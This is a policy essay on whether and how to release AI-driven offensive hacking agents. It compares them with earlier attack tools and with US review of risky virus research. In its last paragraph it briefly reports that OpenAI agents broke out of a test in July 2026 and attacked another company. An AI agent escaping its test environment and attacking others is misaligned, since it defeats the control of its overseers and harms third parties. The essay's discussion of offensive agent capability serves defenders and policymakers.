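Suppose an exploit works on 10,000 machines on the day of publication, and owners patch half of the remaining vulnerable machines every 30 days. One vulnerable machine for one day counts as one machine-day of exposure. The total exposure is 10,000 × 30 ÷ ln 2, or about 433,000 machine-days, and half of it falls in the first 30 days.

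Suppose an agent can break into 5% of a different pool of 10,000 machines. New machines and new mistakes replace those that owners fix, so the agent always has 500 machines open to it. The exploit has far more at first and falls below 500 only after about 130 days. But the agent's total exposure grows by 500 machine-days a day, and passes the exploit's lifetime total after about 866 days.

If users keep connecting the agent to better models and its success rate doubles every 180 days as a result, its exposure after *t* days is 500 × (180 ÷ ln 2) × (2^(*t*/180) − 1). Exposure reaches 433,000 after about 381 days, when the agent can break into about 22% of the pool.

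So far, defenders have only fixed weaknesses as fast as new ones appear. They could also run the agent against their own machines and repair what it finds, so that fewer weaknesses remain.

| How often defenders halve the pool | When an agent that stays at 5% passes the exploit | When an agent that doubles every 180 days passes it |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 866 days | 381 days |
| Every 360 days | Never; stops at 60% of the exploit's total | 509 days |
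| Every 90 days | Never; stops at 15% | Never; stops just under 30% |

An agent whose success rate stays at 5% never catches up if defenders halve the pool at least every 600 days, which might be possible with modest effort. Against the improving agent, they must halve it about every 165 days, even though the agent's success rate can't exceed 100%. Early in the release, the repair rate therefore matters more than whether the agent is published this month or next. Unlike a patch, the repairs have to continue for as long as models keep improving and new weaknesses keep appearing.

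The example may overstate the harm from publishing the agent, because it counts every machine the agent could enter, including some that patient attackers with a scanner could already enter. Publishing adds only the harm that would not have happened otherwise, known as the marginal risk. If most of the 500 machines were already open to ordinary attackers, the agent would take much longer to add 433,000 machine-days of its own.

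### The case that agents are nothing new

CISA's alert of November 2026 supports this more sceptical reading. Although CISA had responded to numerous incidents involving attack agents in the United States, it concluded that these frameworks change neither attackers' techniques nor the vulnerabilities they target. In a laboratory test with GPT-5.5, Cato Networks (2026) similarly found that the main effect was probably to speed up and automate known attacks, not necessarily to discover new exploits. If that is right, agents add little risk for organisations that have fixed their old weaknesses, while the rest were already in danger.

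Sceptics can also point out that general attack tools have existed for decades. There is no single vendor to warn about a scanner, and no patch makes it useless. The makers of Nessus could not sensibly have given 90 days' notice to every company whose software it might examine. Coordinated disclosure was never meant for such tools, so its failure for agents shows only that an agent is a tool, not an exploit. The norms for releasing scanners and exploit frameworks may suit agents well enough.

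A further objection is that the harness may contribute very little. Cochise is 630 lines of code, and Happe and Cito attribute its offensive capability to the models rather than to their own work. They observe that simpler harnesses with better models have gradually replaced the complex early ones. Some attackers don't need a published agent. In one intrusion that Google investigated, the attacker combined an ordinary coding chatbot with a prompt and prewritten instructions, according to CyberInsider's coverage of Google's threat report for the third quarter of 2026. On this view, withholding a harness inconveniences researchers and hardly slows anyone else, and the important decisions about release belong to the companies that make the models.

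The objection about older tools is largely correct, since the lack of a vendor or patch doesn't by itself make agents a new problem. But agents, unlike older tools, can become much more capable without further work by their authors. Metasploit's maintainers have to add each new exploit, so they can decide each time whether to do so. An agent's author decides only once, when publishing it, and much of what the agent can do later will depend on the companies that build future models.

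CISA's finding is less reassuring than it sounds. As CISA warns in the same alert, agents increase the speed and scale of attacks, and old techniques that once took too much labour to use on everybody can produce many new victims. Speed also leaves defenders less time to respond. Vehent cites several cases recorded by Microsoft in which attackers using ARTEX gained privileged access to cloud systems in under three hours. CISA was describing the attacks it had seen so far, so its finding doesn't rule out new techniques from later models.

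How much the harness matters depends on the model. Strong models need little help, but Happe and Cito cite earlier work in which smaller models performed better with a more elaborate harness. CyberEvolver's gain of 13.6 percentage points also came from revising the harness while the model stayed the same. The attackers in South Korea mainly used a mid-tier open-weight model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. A good harness may therefore add most to models whose use nobody can supervise. This weakens the argument that release decisions are only a matter for model makers.

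### What carries over, and whom to warn

If an agent finds a flaw in somebody's product, the person running the agent should still report the flaw in the usual way. Happe and colleagues say explicitly that it makes no difference whether a human or a model found it. An author who tests an agent before publication may find dozens of such flaws. Publishing the run logs before the vendors have fixed the flaws would amount to full disclosure, even if the author thought of the logs only as research data. If the flaw is in a service that an organisation built for itself, the report should go to that organisation.

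Authors also need to check an agent's reports before sending them, or the most time-consuming part of the work falls to volunteers. At cURL, a widely used open-source tool for transferring data, the share of valid security reports fell from about 15% to 5% in 2025 as people sent in false findings generated by AI. The project stopped paying rewards for reports in early 2026. Reports have since improved, but good ones take time too, and the maintainers now spend hours a day on them.

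Reporting these flaws doesn't warn anyone about the agent itself. The nearest substitute for a vendor is probably the company that runs the model, because any change it makes reaches every user at once. Some weeks before publication, an author could show the company how its model behaves in the new harness. Vehent lists several attacks and malicious networks that OpenAI, Microsoft and Anthropic could disrupt because the attackers depended on a hosted model. But he points out that this works only while the attacker remains a customer, and someone using an open-weight model doesn't have to be one.

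Makers of security products could use early access to the agent to learn what its attacks look like. They would gain less from this than from a sample of ordinary malware, because an agent may leave no malware behind. Vehent writes that in the South Korean attacks, no single request looked abnormal, and defenders could see the intrusion only by considering many weak signals together.

Public agencies and coordinators such as CISA and CERT/CC can reach far more organisations than an author could. CISA published its alert at the end of November 2026, more than four months after ARTEX came out, when attackers had already used it widely. An author who gave an agency advance notice could explain which common weaknesses the agent exploits most reliably, and the agency could prepare its advice before the first attacks. Organisations might still not act on a warning about attacks that hadn't happened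 yet.

None of these recipients can end the danger the way a vendor can with a patch. The closest equivalent to the period before a patch would be a head start in which defenders could run the agent and attackers could not. It would be better to end the head start based on how many of the weaknesses found by the agent have been fixed than after a set number of days, since the benefit comes from the repairs. However, someone would have to collect that information from organisations that don't usually share it.

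## How attack tools and exploit frameworks have been released

In 1995, Dan Farmer and Wietse Venema gave defenders a head start before publicly releasing a scanner called SATAN. The maintainers of Metasploit, a later exploit framework, give it to everyone, while the company behind Cobalt Strike, a tool for imitating intruders, sells it only to customers it has vetted. Attackers obtained all three, but the way each was released affected how easily they did so and how well defenders could respond.

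### SATAN's head start

SATAN, the Security Administrator Tool for Analyzing Networks, searched networked computers for about a dozen common weaknesses, such as a password file that strangers could copy, and reported them without breaking in. Brown (1995), in *California biker lets Satan ride out on the Internet*, reports that an industry newspaper nevertheless likened the tool's release to "mailing assault rifles to 5,000 random homes".

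Farmer and Venema released SATAN in three steps, and Dietz (1995), in *Summary*, passed the plan on to a mailing list for system administrators. Selected experts got the program on February 24, selected major sites got it on March 15, and the public could download it from April 5. The experts had the program 40 days before the public. Farmer and Venema published the documentation on March 15, which gave other administrators three weeks to read which weaknesses SATAN looked for and fix them before its public release.

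Farmer and Venema thought of four levels of scan for SATAN but never built the fourth, which would have broken into systems. In *What SATAN Is* (1995), their public description of it, they acknowledge that intruders already have more intrusive tools. They write that they had such tools themselves but did not intend to give them to the world at large.

Defenders got a good deal of help. SATAN included instructions for fixing each problem it found. The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC, 1995) examined a pre-release version and told administrators what to fix, which free tools could already find the weaknesses and how to recognise a scan in their logs. CIAC, the US Department of Energy's incident-response team, wrote a detector called Courtney, which looks for a machine that connects to many services in a short time. Its documentation, *Courtney* (1995), is dated March 31, five days before SATAN's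 public release. CIAC later gathered IBM's relevant patches into a single notice.

Much of the argument was about whether SATAN added anything to what attackers could already do. Brown reported that all the flaws it looked for were already public, but that only dedicated administrators knew where to find the information. The CERT Coordination Center agreed that the flaws were old, but warned that an easy tool for finding them increased the threat to anyone who hadn't fixed them. CISA made much the same point about attack agents 31 years later. *A Look at SATAN* (Fisher, 1995) described a race in which a system's safety would depend on who ran SATAN against it first.

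The precautions were imperfect. Christopher Klaus, who had written a rival scanner, said in a message that Dietz reproduced that early versions of SATAN had been available to the "computer underground" for some time. Users could also add their own checks, and the CERT Coordination Center warned that modified versions might include code to break in. Leaving out the fourth level therefore left attackers with more work to do, but couldn't stop them from adding it. Even honest users could cause trouble, because in one mode SATAN also scanned computers its operator had not listed, including other people's.

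Farmer's employer would have preferred a different rule. In Farrow (2014), *Interview with Dan Farmer*, Farmer recalls a meeting with a vice president and lawyers at Silicon Graphics shortly before the release. They suggested giving SATAN only to the company's customers, turning it into a product or not releasing it at all. He refused and left. (Brown reported at the time that the company had fired him.)

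The predicted disaster didn't come, at least not immediately. Two days after SATAN's release, Klaus (1995), in *SATAN ATTACKS EVERYWHERE*, mocked the warnings and asked whether CERT had seen a large rise in break-ins. He thought few attackers would bother with a program that needed several other pieces of software and 32 megabytes of memory, a lot at the time. But two days was too soon to judge, and Klaus was announcing a new version of his own scanner in the same message. The obstacles were also temporary, since ordinary computers soon had enough memory. Farmer later remarked that "the Internet survived", which is true but doesn't show how many break-ins SATAN made easier.

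### Metasploit and its missing conveniences

HD Moore began Metasploit in 2003, and Rapid7 bought it in 2009. Anyone can download the framework, read its code and contribute a module, which is usually an exploit for one flaw. Most modules target flaws that are already public and have a fix.

This arrangement gives defenders nearly everything attackers get. Defenders can use a module to test their patches and alarms, as they would any published proof of concept, and many modules can also check for a flaw without exploiting it. But no one gets early access. A small company without a security team gets the module on the same day as a criminal and is likely to take longer to act on it.

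Metasploit's maintainers can still delay a module or leave out features that would make mass attacks easier. They did both with BlueKeep, a serious flaw in older versions of Windows that could have let an attack spread from machine to machine by itself. Microsoft released a fix on May 14, 2019, and Rapid7 announced a Metasploit module 115 days later, on September 6. By default, the module only checked whether a machine was likely to be vulnerable. To exploit the machine, users had to enter details about the target by hand because the module could not detect them automatically.

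Attackers used the Metasploit module's code despite its missing conveniences. In early November 2019, the security researcher Kevin Beaumont noticed that most of the decoy machines he had set up to attract BlueKeep attacks were crashing. Another researcher, Marcus Hutchins, found that the attackers had reused code from the module and were trying to install software that mines cryptocurrency. The crashes suggest that they didn't fully understand the code. Many people had feared an attack that would spread by itself, but this one didn't, and owners had had more than five months to install the fix.

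Metasploit's maintainers have not always waited for a fix before publishing an exploit. In August 2012 they added a module for a Java flaw three days before Oracle released a patch. Attackers were already exploiting the flaw, so the maintainers could argue that defenders needed a way to test their own systems, but the module also gave the exploit to people who did not have it. This is the old argument over full disclosure, and the norms for single exploits still apply when an exploit is released in a framework.

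### Cobalt Strike and its leaked copies

Security professionals commonly release attack tools as open source, but sellers of commercial products like Cobalt Strike often check a buyer's background first, according to *On the Ethics of Using LLMs for Offensive Security* (Happe and Cito, 2025). Testers use Cobalt Strike, which dates from 2012 and was bought by Fortra in 2020, to imitate an intruder already inside a network and see whether anyone notices. Such background checks are an early form of vetted access, in which a supplier gives a capability only to users whose identity and purpose it has checked.

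Fortra therefore withholds the whole program from everyone else, but this rule fails when somebody leaks a copy. Criminals removed the licence checks from older versions and traded them on illegal marketplaces. According to Microsoft, attackers used one of these cracked copies against Ireland's public health service in 2021 and took control of more than 80% of its computer systems. Microsoft also estimated that hackers had used cracked copies in attempts to infect about 1.5 million devices over two years, though not all of these attempts necessarily succeeded.

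Many operators of leaked copies left the default settings unchanged, which made their servers easy for defenders to recognise. Recorded Future found that servers with these settings made up 13.5% of the control servers (machines used to direct software running on other computers) it identified in 2020, though some presumably belonged to honest testers. In November 2022, Google published detection rules for the older versions. Cracked copies were usually at least one version behind, so the rules could detect them without flagging customers who used the current version.

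In 2023, Microsoft, Fortra and Health-ISAC, through which health organisations share information about threats, went to court to help remove illegal copies of a legitimate security tool. Microsoft wrote in *Stopping cybercriminals from abusing security tools* that it had previously targeted the control servers of particular malware families. Cybersecurity Dive reported that the partners took over more than 200 internet domains, mostly under US jurisdiction. Police joined the effort in June 2024 with an operation led by Britain's National Crime Agency. Europol said that investigators had reported 690 internet addresses to service providers in 27 countries, and that 593 were offline by the end of the week.

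In March 2025 Fortra announced that the number of unauthorised copies of Cobalt Strike seen in use had fallen by 80% in two years. The figure comes from Fortra's *Stopping Cybercriminals from Abusing Cobalt Strike*. TechTarget's *Cobalt Strike abuse drops 80% following takedown campaign* and The Record's *Malicious use of Cobalt Strike down 80% after crackdown, Fortra says* both repeated it. Fortra sells Cobalt Strike and took part in the takedown campaign, so it has an interest in the result.

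The figure counts observed copies, not attacks. A single copy can be used for one attack or for hundreds, and the count would also fall if criminals got better at hiding. Faster takedowns alone could produce much of the decline. Fortra told Cybersecurity Dive that the time from detecting an unauthorised server to shutting it down had dropped to less than a week in the US and less than two weeks worldwide. Suppose criminals set up 100 servers a week, and each used to last five weeks but now lasts one. The number online at any moment falls from 500 to 100, or by 80%, although criminals are setting up as many as before. Faster takedowns would still be worthwhile, because a server that disappears after a week is less useful to its owner, but attacks wouldn't necessarily fall by 80%.

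Some criminals probably switched to other software. Happe and Cito mention comparable control tools that anyone can download, such as Sliver, Mythic and Havoc. To find out whether the campaign reduced harm overall, one would have to count intrusions that used any of these tools as well as those that used Cobalt Strike.

A licence doesn't give the vendor complete control even over its own customers' copies. *Cobalt Strike 4.13.1 and License Reissuance* (Harrison, 2026) reports that Fortra revoked all current licence keys in December 2026 after what the company called an "AI-driven cybersecurity event". Fortra believes the attackers didn't affect customer information or the download packages. It is issuing new keys and a version that rejects the old ones, but existing installations will work until their licences expire.

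### The dispute of 2019 and 2020

In 2019, security professionals renewed a years-old argument over the public release of attack tools. One of the best-known critics was Andrew Thompson, then at the security company FireEye. In a December essay, he objected to unrestricted release, which he thought gave attackers capabilities they would otherwise have to buy or build. He did not object to testers making such tools or sharing them with people they trust. Brent Cook of Rapid7 had defended open access in September, when he announced the BlueKeep module. He argued that defenders need to understand what attackers can do, and that many of them depend on free tools to find out.

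Supporters of release also say that publishing tools helps train newcomers in a field with too few people. According to Virus Bulletin's *VB2020 presentation & paper* (2020), critics see publication as irresponsible outsourcing for attackers, while supporters see it as a valuable resource for researchers and defenders.

The disagreement is largely about what attackers would do without the published tools. If they would write something equally good within a week, withholding a tool mostly hurts testers. Happe and Cito endorse a similar argument, that restrictions hurt lawful users more because criminals can buy equivalents on the black market. Cobalt Strike partly supports this, since criminals did get copies, but the copies were old and had to be run on servers that kept disappearing. Thompson's argument holds even if attackers keep some access, as long as they lose some time and money. It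 is strongest for attackers who couldn't build the tool themselves and weakest for well-funded intelligence services.

Litvak (2020), in *Advanced Pasta Threat*, noted that there was very little evidence for either side and set out to collect some. He worked at Intezer, a security company with a large database of malware code. He wrote a program that compiled dozens of published code libraries in many different ways, since the same source code can look different after compilation. The program then searched the database for matches. Litvak combined the results with known cases from public reports to map which groups had used which tools.

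The study covered 129 open-source tools, according to Information Security Buzz (2020). Litvak looked for their use by groups ranging from small-time malware gangs to state-backed hackers and found many previously unreported connections. ZDNet reported at the time that groups at every level widely used the tools, particularly libraries for hiding code in a computer's memory and tools for remote control. Attackers seldom used tools that were hard to operate, even powerful ones.

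This is good evidence that attackers use published tools, but it doesn't show how many attacks the tools caused or how much harm they did. Litvak examined 129 tools, but he could see only the malware that Intezer had collected and the reports that others had written. He couldn't observe what the same groups would have done if nobody had released the tools, or how often defenders used them to prevent an attack.

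Attackers' use of published libraries can also help defenders detect their malware. Litvak explained in The Daily Swig's *Malware cartographers offer their insights* that compiled code is harder to disguise than text, so a defender can write a detection rule for a published library and catch any malware that contains it. In June 2020, Intezer had used this method to find many samples of tools belonging to Lazarus, a North Korean hacking group, that almost no antivirus products recognised. According to ZDNet, Litvak suggested that tool authors help by deliberately making their tools hard to operate or putting unusual values into the code. The author of Mimikatz, a widely used credential-stealing tool, had done something like this. By default, the login tickets it forges are valid for ten years, which no normal network would allow.

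### Mirai, a system that attacked unattended

All these tools need a human operator, so they are imperfect precedents for attack agents. The closest earlier case is Mirai, malware that hijacked cameras, routers and video recorders in 2016. Each infected device searched the internet for others and tried a short list of factory-set passwords on them, so no human had to pick the next device. The operators did choose which websites to knock offline by flooding them with traffic from the hijacked devices, known collectively as a botnet.

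On September 30, 2016, Paras Jha posted Mirai's source code on a hacker forum under the name Anna-senpai. He was one of three men who later pleaded guilty to creating Mirai. The usual reasons for publishing don't apply to this release, which made it harder to tell the three apart from anyone else with the code.

In *Understanding the Mirai Botnet*, presented at the USENIX Security conference, Antonakakis, April and colleagues (2017) tracked Mirai for seven months. They combined records of traffic to unused internet addresses, scans of infected devices, samples of the malware and logs of the commands its operators sent. Mirai infected nearly 65,000 devices in its first 20 hours, in August 2016. For most of the period it had between 200,000 and 300,000 devices, with a short peak of about 600,000 in late November. By the end of February 2017 it had fallen to about 100,000.

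These figures help separate some of the effects of the release from other causes. Mirai was already dangerous before anyone published it. On September 21, its operators had used it against the website of the journalist Brian Krebs in one of the largest attacks recorded up to then. The release also can't by itself explain the peak in November, which came after some operators combined the released code with a home-router exploit that a researcher had published separately earlier that month.

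The release increased the number of people running such botnets. Antonakakis and colleagues identified 33 groups of control servers that shared no infrastructure. On October 21, three weeks after the release, an attack on Dyn, a company that helps browsers find websites, made Twitter, Netflix and many other services unreachable for hours. In 2020, a person who had been a minor at the time of the attack pleaded guilty to helping build the botnet involved, a variant of Mirai. Without the release, some of these operators would no doubt have found other software, such as BASHLITE, a similar but older botnet whose code had leaked in 2015, but it seems unlikely that all of them would have done so as quickly or successfully.

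The 33 Mirai botnets competed for the same insecure devices, and once a variant had taken one over it tried to keep the others out, so the number of infected devices did not grow 33-fold. Publishing an attack agent might similarly lead many attackers to try to break into the same badly protected organisations. That overlap would limit the harm less than it did with Mirai, because two criminals can rob the same company and each can steal or encrypt different data. A published agent could also reach victims that Mirai couldn't. Mirai could try only the passwords on its list until someone wrote new code, whereas an agent with a better model can try methods that its author never included.

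The original Mirai code put an unusual value into the traffic it sent when looking for new devices, and enough variants kept it that Antonakakis and colleagues could use it to count infections. Jha hadn't intended the value for tracking. A researcher publishing a tool could include such a marker deliberately, though a careful attacker would remove it.

### Licences, signatures and missing features

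In 2025, Happe and Cito compared language-model attack software to generic attack tools and concluded that authors could publish harnesses and prompts in the same way. They thought an agent's greater independence called for measures such as human approval, not for withholding the agent. By July 2026, agents had become much more capable, and Happe and Cito were less confident. Happe, Wachter and colleagues wrote that the lack of reliable safeguards justifies discussing proportionate limits on access to models and tools, at least until defenders are better prepared.

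A licence like Cobalt Strike's depends on an owner who can refuse buyers and pursue unauthorised copies. Fortra and Microsoft could ask a court to act because the copies were illegal. A developer who releases an agent as open source gives everyone permission to copy it, and usually can't take that back. ThreatBook ended the open-source version of CyberStrikeAI, an AI penetration-testing tool, after attackers used it, but The Hacker News' *ThreatBook Kills Open-Source Version of CyberStrikeAI* (2026) reports that independent forks, or copies of the project, are still available. Selling an agent under licence would avoid giving that permission, but copies could still be stolen, and the licence offers little protection if the harness is short. Cochise is so short that a competent programmer who knows the design might find it easier to rewrite than to steal. A licence works best when the agent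 runs only on the seller's own servers, as with a hosted testing service, because customers then have no copy to leak.

Signatures rely on something that stays the same from one attack to the next. Published agents contain some fixed code and standing prompts, which can help with detection, but the model writes many new commands each time, and the user can replace the model. Detectors like Courtney may therefore be more useful than rules that recognise particular code. Courtney raises an alarm when one machine contacts too many services too quickly, without having to recognise SATAN itself. Agents often work fast as well, but an authorised test sets off the same alarm.

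Leaving out a feature helps only if users can't easily replace it. SATAN's users had to write code if they wanted it to break in, and Metasploit's users had to find out details of their targets. With an agent, the model can do much of this work. Happe and Cito give the example of Incalmo, an early agent whose developers argued that it could do only limited harm because it contained just five exploits. In the developers' own tests, it fully succeeded in 5 of 10 simulated networks and partly succeeded in 9 of 10. In these simulations, five exploits were evidently enough for substantial success when a model decided how to combine them with its other capabilities.

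Staged release would prepare defenders less fully for an agent than it did for SATAN, though it seems the easiest rule to copy because it needs neither a licence nor a secret feature. An agent's author could give it to experts first, publish its documentation and wait for somebody to build a detector. With SATAN, CERT could describe everything the tool looked for in a single advisory, and administrators could work through the list before April 5. Testers could compile a similar list for an agent by running it with current models, but the list would become incomplete as soon as someone connected the agent to a better model.

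## How risky virus research is reviewed and published

The makers of SATAN, Metasploit and Cobalt Strike built their tools first and decided afterwards who could have them. Biologists once handled dangerous virus research in much the same way. Since a dispute over two bird flu papers in 2011 and 2012, the US government has tried to review such research before it begins, when it can still prevent an experiment by refusing to fund it.

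The dispute was about gain-of-function research, meaning experiments that give a pathogen new or stronger abilities. Scientists also use the phrase for any mutation that gives an organism a new property, dangerous or not. Epstein (2025) writes in *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* that this ambiguity complicated policy for a decade. At a Senate hearing in 2021, Senator Rand Paul and Anthony Fauci, then head of the US infectious-disease institute, shouted at each other about whether the government had funded gain-of-function research in Wuhan. Paul meant work that made a virus more harmful, while Fauci meant work that needed a special review under the rules of the time.

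### The two H5N1 papers

H5N1 is a bird flu virus that hardly ever passed from person to person but had killed more than half of the few people known to have caught it. The true death rate may be lower, since the count leaves out people who never saw a doctor. In September 2011, Ron Fouchier of Erasmus Medical Center in the Netherlands told a conference in Malta that his team had altered the virus so that it spread between ferrets, the usual stand-in for humans in flu research. According to *Principals, Agents, and the Intersection between Scientists and Policy-Makers*, he called the result "probably one of the most dangerous viruses you can make". Fouchier submitted his paper to *Science*. Yoshihiro Kawaoka of the University of Wisconsin–Madison, who had done similar work, submitted his to *Nature*.

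The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a panel that advises the US government on research that others could misuse, examined both papers that autumn. In December, all 23 members voted to ask the journals to remove the details needed to repeat the experiments. Researchers with a good reason to see those details would still get them. According to *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics*, the board's main reason was that the benefits, such as monitoring bird populations for dangerous mutations, did not justify the risk of misuse.

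The board could only advise, and *Reconsidering the need for gain-of-function research on enhanced potential pandemic pathogens* notes that there was no precedent for withholding publicly funded results on these grounds after scientists had submitted them. Both journals agreed anyway, but Holtcamp (2012) reports in *One Study, Two Paths* that *Science* did so on the condition that the government produce a written plan for getting the missing details to responsible scientists who asked for them.

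In January 2012, 39 flu researchers, including Fouchier and Kawaoka, agreed to stop such experiments for 60 days, but the pause lasted a year. In February, 22 scientists and health officials from 11 countries met at the World Health Organization in Geneva and called for full publication. The US government then asked the board to review revised papers with more detail on how easily the altered viruses spread. In March the board reversed itself, voting unanimously to recommend publishing one paper in full and 12 to 6 to recommend publishing the other. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper on May 2, and *Science* published Fouchier's later that year.

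The board had come to think the viruses were less dangerous than they first seemed. Ken Berns, a board member, also gave Holtcamp a practical reason. Nobody had a good way to send the details to the people abroad who needed them, and no agency would take on the job. The original compromise therefore failed partly because there was no office to run it. Anyone who wants to publish an attack agent with parts missing and share the rest with trusted defenders will need such an office too.

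Journals were also badly placed to make these decisions. Of the 155 life-science journals that replied to a survey of 400, only 7.7% had a written policy on dual-use papers. Holtcamp adds that editors may be unable to judge a security risk, and that once a manuscript exists it is virtually impossible to stop it from spreading.

### From the journal to the grant application

In March 2012, the White House issued a policy that moved the main decision to the funding stage. The government has since changed the rules several times.

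| Rules | What triggered a review | Who decided | What they could order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 dual-use policy | Work with any of 15 listed pathogens and toxins that might have any of 7 effects | The agency offering the money | A safety plan; failing that, a request to remove details, secrecy, or no money |
| 2014 funding pause | Work expected to make flu, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or better at spreading through the air between mammals | Heads of funding agencies, who could grant urgent exceptions | No money until a new policy existed |
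| 2017 framework | Work expected to produce a highly transmissible and highly virulent human pathogen | The health department, above the funding agency | Approval, changes to the work, or no money |
| 2024 policy | Much the same, but including pathogens that cause only moderate disease | A department-level panel | The same |
| 2026 policy | Work with any pathogen that might have any of 7 effects and serious consequences for society | The funding agency, after an independent body's recommendation | Changes to the work, or no money; an outright ban on the most dangerous work |

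The 2014 pause followed accidents at leading US government laboratories. Staff had shipped live anthrax they thought was dead, found forgotten vials of smallpox virus and contaminated a mild flu strain with H5N1. None of these accidents involved an enhanced virus, but they made it harder to argue that good laboratories don't make mistakes. The Cambridge Working Group, a group of scientists, wanted to curtail the creation of potential pandemic viruses until somebody had measured the risks and compared the work with safer methods. Another group, Scientists for Science, which included Fouchier and Kawaoka, replied that the work was essential and researchers could do it safely. They added that nobody could calculate its benefits accurately because results are often unexpected.

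The 2017 framework ended the pause for research funded by the health department. Officials now asked what an experiment was likely to produce instead of relying on a list of viruses, so a harmless-looking starting point didn't exempt an experiment from review. Some researchers objected that nobody can know in advance what an experiment will produce. Epstein answers that a review meant to prevent dangerous experiments has to rely on expectations, because waiting for the results would defeat its purpose.

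To get funding under the 2017 framework, a project also had to involve a pathogen that was a credible source of a future pandemic. Epstein calls this the "No Blue Sky" principle and considers it the most important criterion. Studying a virus that would never arise outside the laboratory creates a danger without protecting anyone from an existing one. The 2024 policy dropped this criterion, though it still required the benefits to justify the risks. Epstein worries that researchers could now argue that basic knowledge might someday be valuable enough to justify almost any risk.

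The 2024 policy was stricter in other respects. It ended an exemption for vaccine development and disease monitoring. Zimmer and Mueller (2024) report that the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, a longtime critic of the government's rules, gave the policy an A minus but was disappointed that the public would not get detailed information about the risky research.

That policy was due to take effect on May 6, 2025. The same month, President Trump issued an executive order that suspended federal funding for potentially dangerous gain-of-function research and called for new rules. The Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health reported that Lipsitch cautiously supported the order, while several other experts thought its wording was broad enough to stop useful, low-risk work.

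The U.S. Government issued the new rules on July 20, 2026, in *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026). They replace all the earlier policies in the table and for the first time forbid federal funding for a whole class of experiments. In *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), the director of NIH, the main US funder of medical research, defends the ban, arguing that such research can endanger American lives.

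The policy gave agencies until October 18, 2026, to set up the independent review body. It sets deadlines of November 17 and January 16, 2027, for their detailed guidance. Neither the body nor NIH's guidance appears to have been in place by early December. UCSF's *NIH Announces U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* says that projects NIH flagged in 2025 stay paused until NIH has its own requirements. In August, NIH (2026) proposed extending its laboratory safety rules, which now cover genetic engineering, to all biohazards.

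### How the 2026 review works

An applicant for federal money must first state in writing whether the project is, or might be, dangerous gain-of-function research. The definition covers seven outcomes, such as making a pathogen spread more easily, helping it resist treatment or bringing back an extinct one. An outcome counts only if it could seriously harm society. This harm can include an "information hazard", which is danger from what others could learn from the work.

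If the answer is "might be", the applicant and a committee of at least five experts at the same institution weigh the risks against the benefits. If the agency is still interested, the applicant and committee write a fuller assessment and a plan for changing the experiment so that it doesn't fall under the ban. The independent body then has about 90 days to make its recommendation. It must publish its members' names and confirm that they have no conflicts of interest. Intelligence and law-enforcement agencies can give it information.

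After the grant is awarded, the local committee checks the project at least once a year. If the work turns out to be dangerous gain-of-function research, the scientists must stop immediately and tell the agency within 24 hours. Those who fail to recognise or report it can lose their funding and be ineligible for more for up to five years. The policy is much less demanding of journals, which "could consider" stricter review for such papers.

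This procedure depends on somebody noticing that a project needs review, and the earlier rules were bad at ensuring that. The health department reviewed only four proposals in the seven years after 2017. It approved two with changes, funded the less risky part of the third and rejected the fourth. Yet in a survey of biosafety professionals, 63 of 361 said their institutions did work that might create an enhanced potential pandemic pathogen. Several of the 63 may have worked at the same institution, and some may have misunderstood the term. Epstein isn't reassured, because either the people in charge of safety didn't know what the rules covered or most of the relevant work escaped review.

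To address this, the 2026 policy lets the independent body audit up to 25% of the projects whose applicants said they were not dangerous. The audits should catch some mistakes, but they cannot clarify the definition. The policy bans dangerous research outright, yet a footnote says that reviewers should weigh the possible benefit to medicine against the possible harm. An applicant could reasonably wonder whether a useful enough experiment is exempt from the ban. In a *Science* report quoted in SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*, Lipsitch similarly complained that the policy could be anything from too permissive to too restrictive, depending on how officials apply it.

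Other critics think the policy will mainly stop harmless work. Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), an article on a Chinese news site, reports that about half of the 40 projects paused since 2025 concern tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. In the same article, Gigi Gronvall, an immunologist at Johns Hopkins, says the policy was meant to discourage all infectious-disease research. Experts quoted in Martonicz's *Can We Prepare for the Next Pandemic Without Studying Dangerous Pathogens?* (2026) warn that limits on carefully regulated research could leave countries less prepared for outbreaks.

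Supporters of strict review have argued that it needn't affect many scientists. Holtcamp cites two surveys of NIH records from the 2000s. In one, reviewers flagged 2.9% of 3,444 progress reports as possibly dual-use. In the other, they flagged 1.6% of 734 project registrations as possibly more dangerous, but concluded after a closer look that none could readily be used to harm the public. The number of projects affected depends on which research the review covers, though, and the 2026 definition is much broader than the 2017 one. Richard Ebright, a microbiologist who thought the H5N1 experiments should never have taken place, argued that a serious accident would bring a harsh reaction against biomedical research as a whole.

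### Viruses and attack agents compared

Researchers make both enhanced viruses and attack agents to study threats, and other people could misuse either one. But the two differ in ways that affect whether the same rules would work for both.

Building an attack agent takes far fewer resources than making a biological weapon. A biologist needs a laboratory, materials and practical skill that a paper can't fully convey. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo tried to obtain and spread anthrax and botulinum toxin, but failed. By contrast, an agent like Cochise has little code and is cheap to run. Delaying a paper or refusing a grant therefore leaves most would-be imitators of virus research with a great deal still to do, but leaves those who want to copy an agent with perhaps a few days' programming.

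Defences can also be distributed faster for software than for viruses, at least for single flaws. The first COVID-19 vaccines were developed unusually fast but still took most of a year, and health workers then had to inject people one by one. A software company can send a fix to millions of machines in a day. No single fix stops an agent, but defenders can run the agent to find their own weaknesses, whereas releasing a dangerous virus in a town would not protect it. The case for publishing is therefore stronger for agents than for viruses.

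Nobody can recall an escaped virus. It copies itself, and the people it infects spread it without meaning to. Published agent code is just as hard to recall, but it does nothing until someone connects it to a model and runs it. A company can often rebuild its systems after an attack, though it can't get stolen secrets back. None of the agent attacks known by December 2026 did harm comparable to a pandemic, so a rule strict enough for the worst viruses would probably be too strict for most agents.

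However, the danger in both fields can begin before publication. The 2014 accidents happened inside laboratories, and the OpenAI agents that broke out of a test in July 2026 attacked another company though no one had published them. A review that starts at submission comes too late to prevent either kind of accident.

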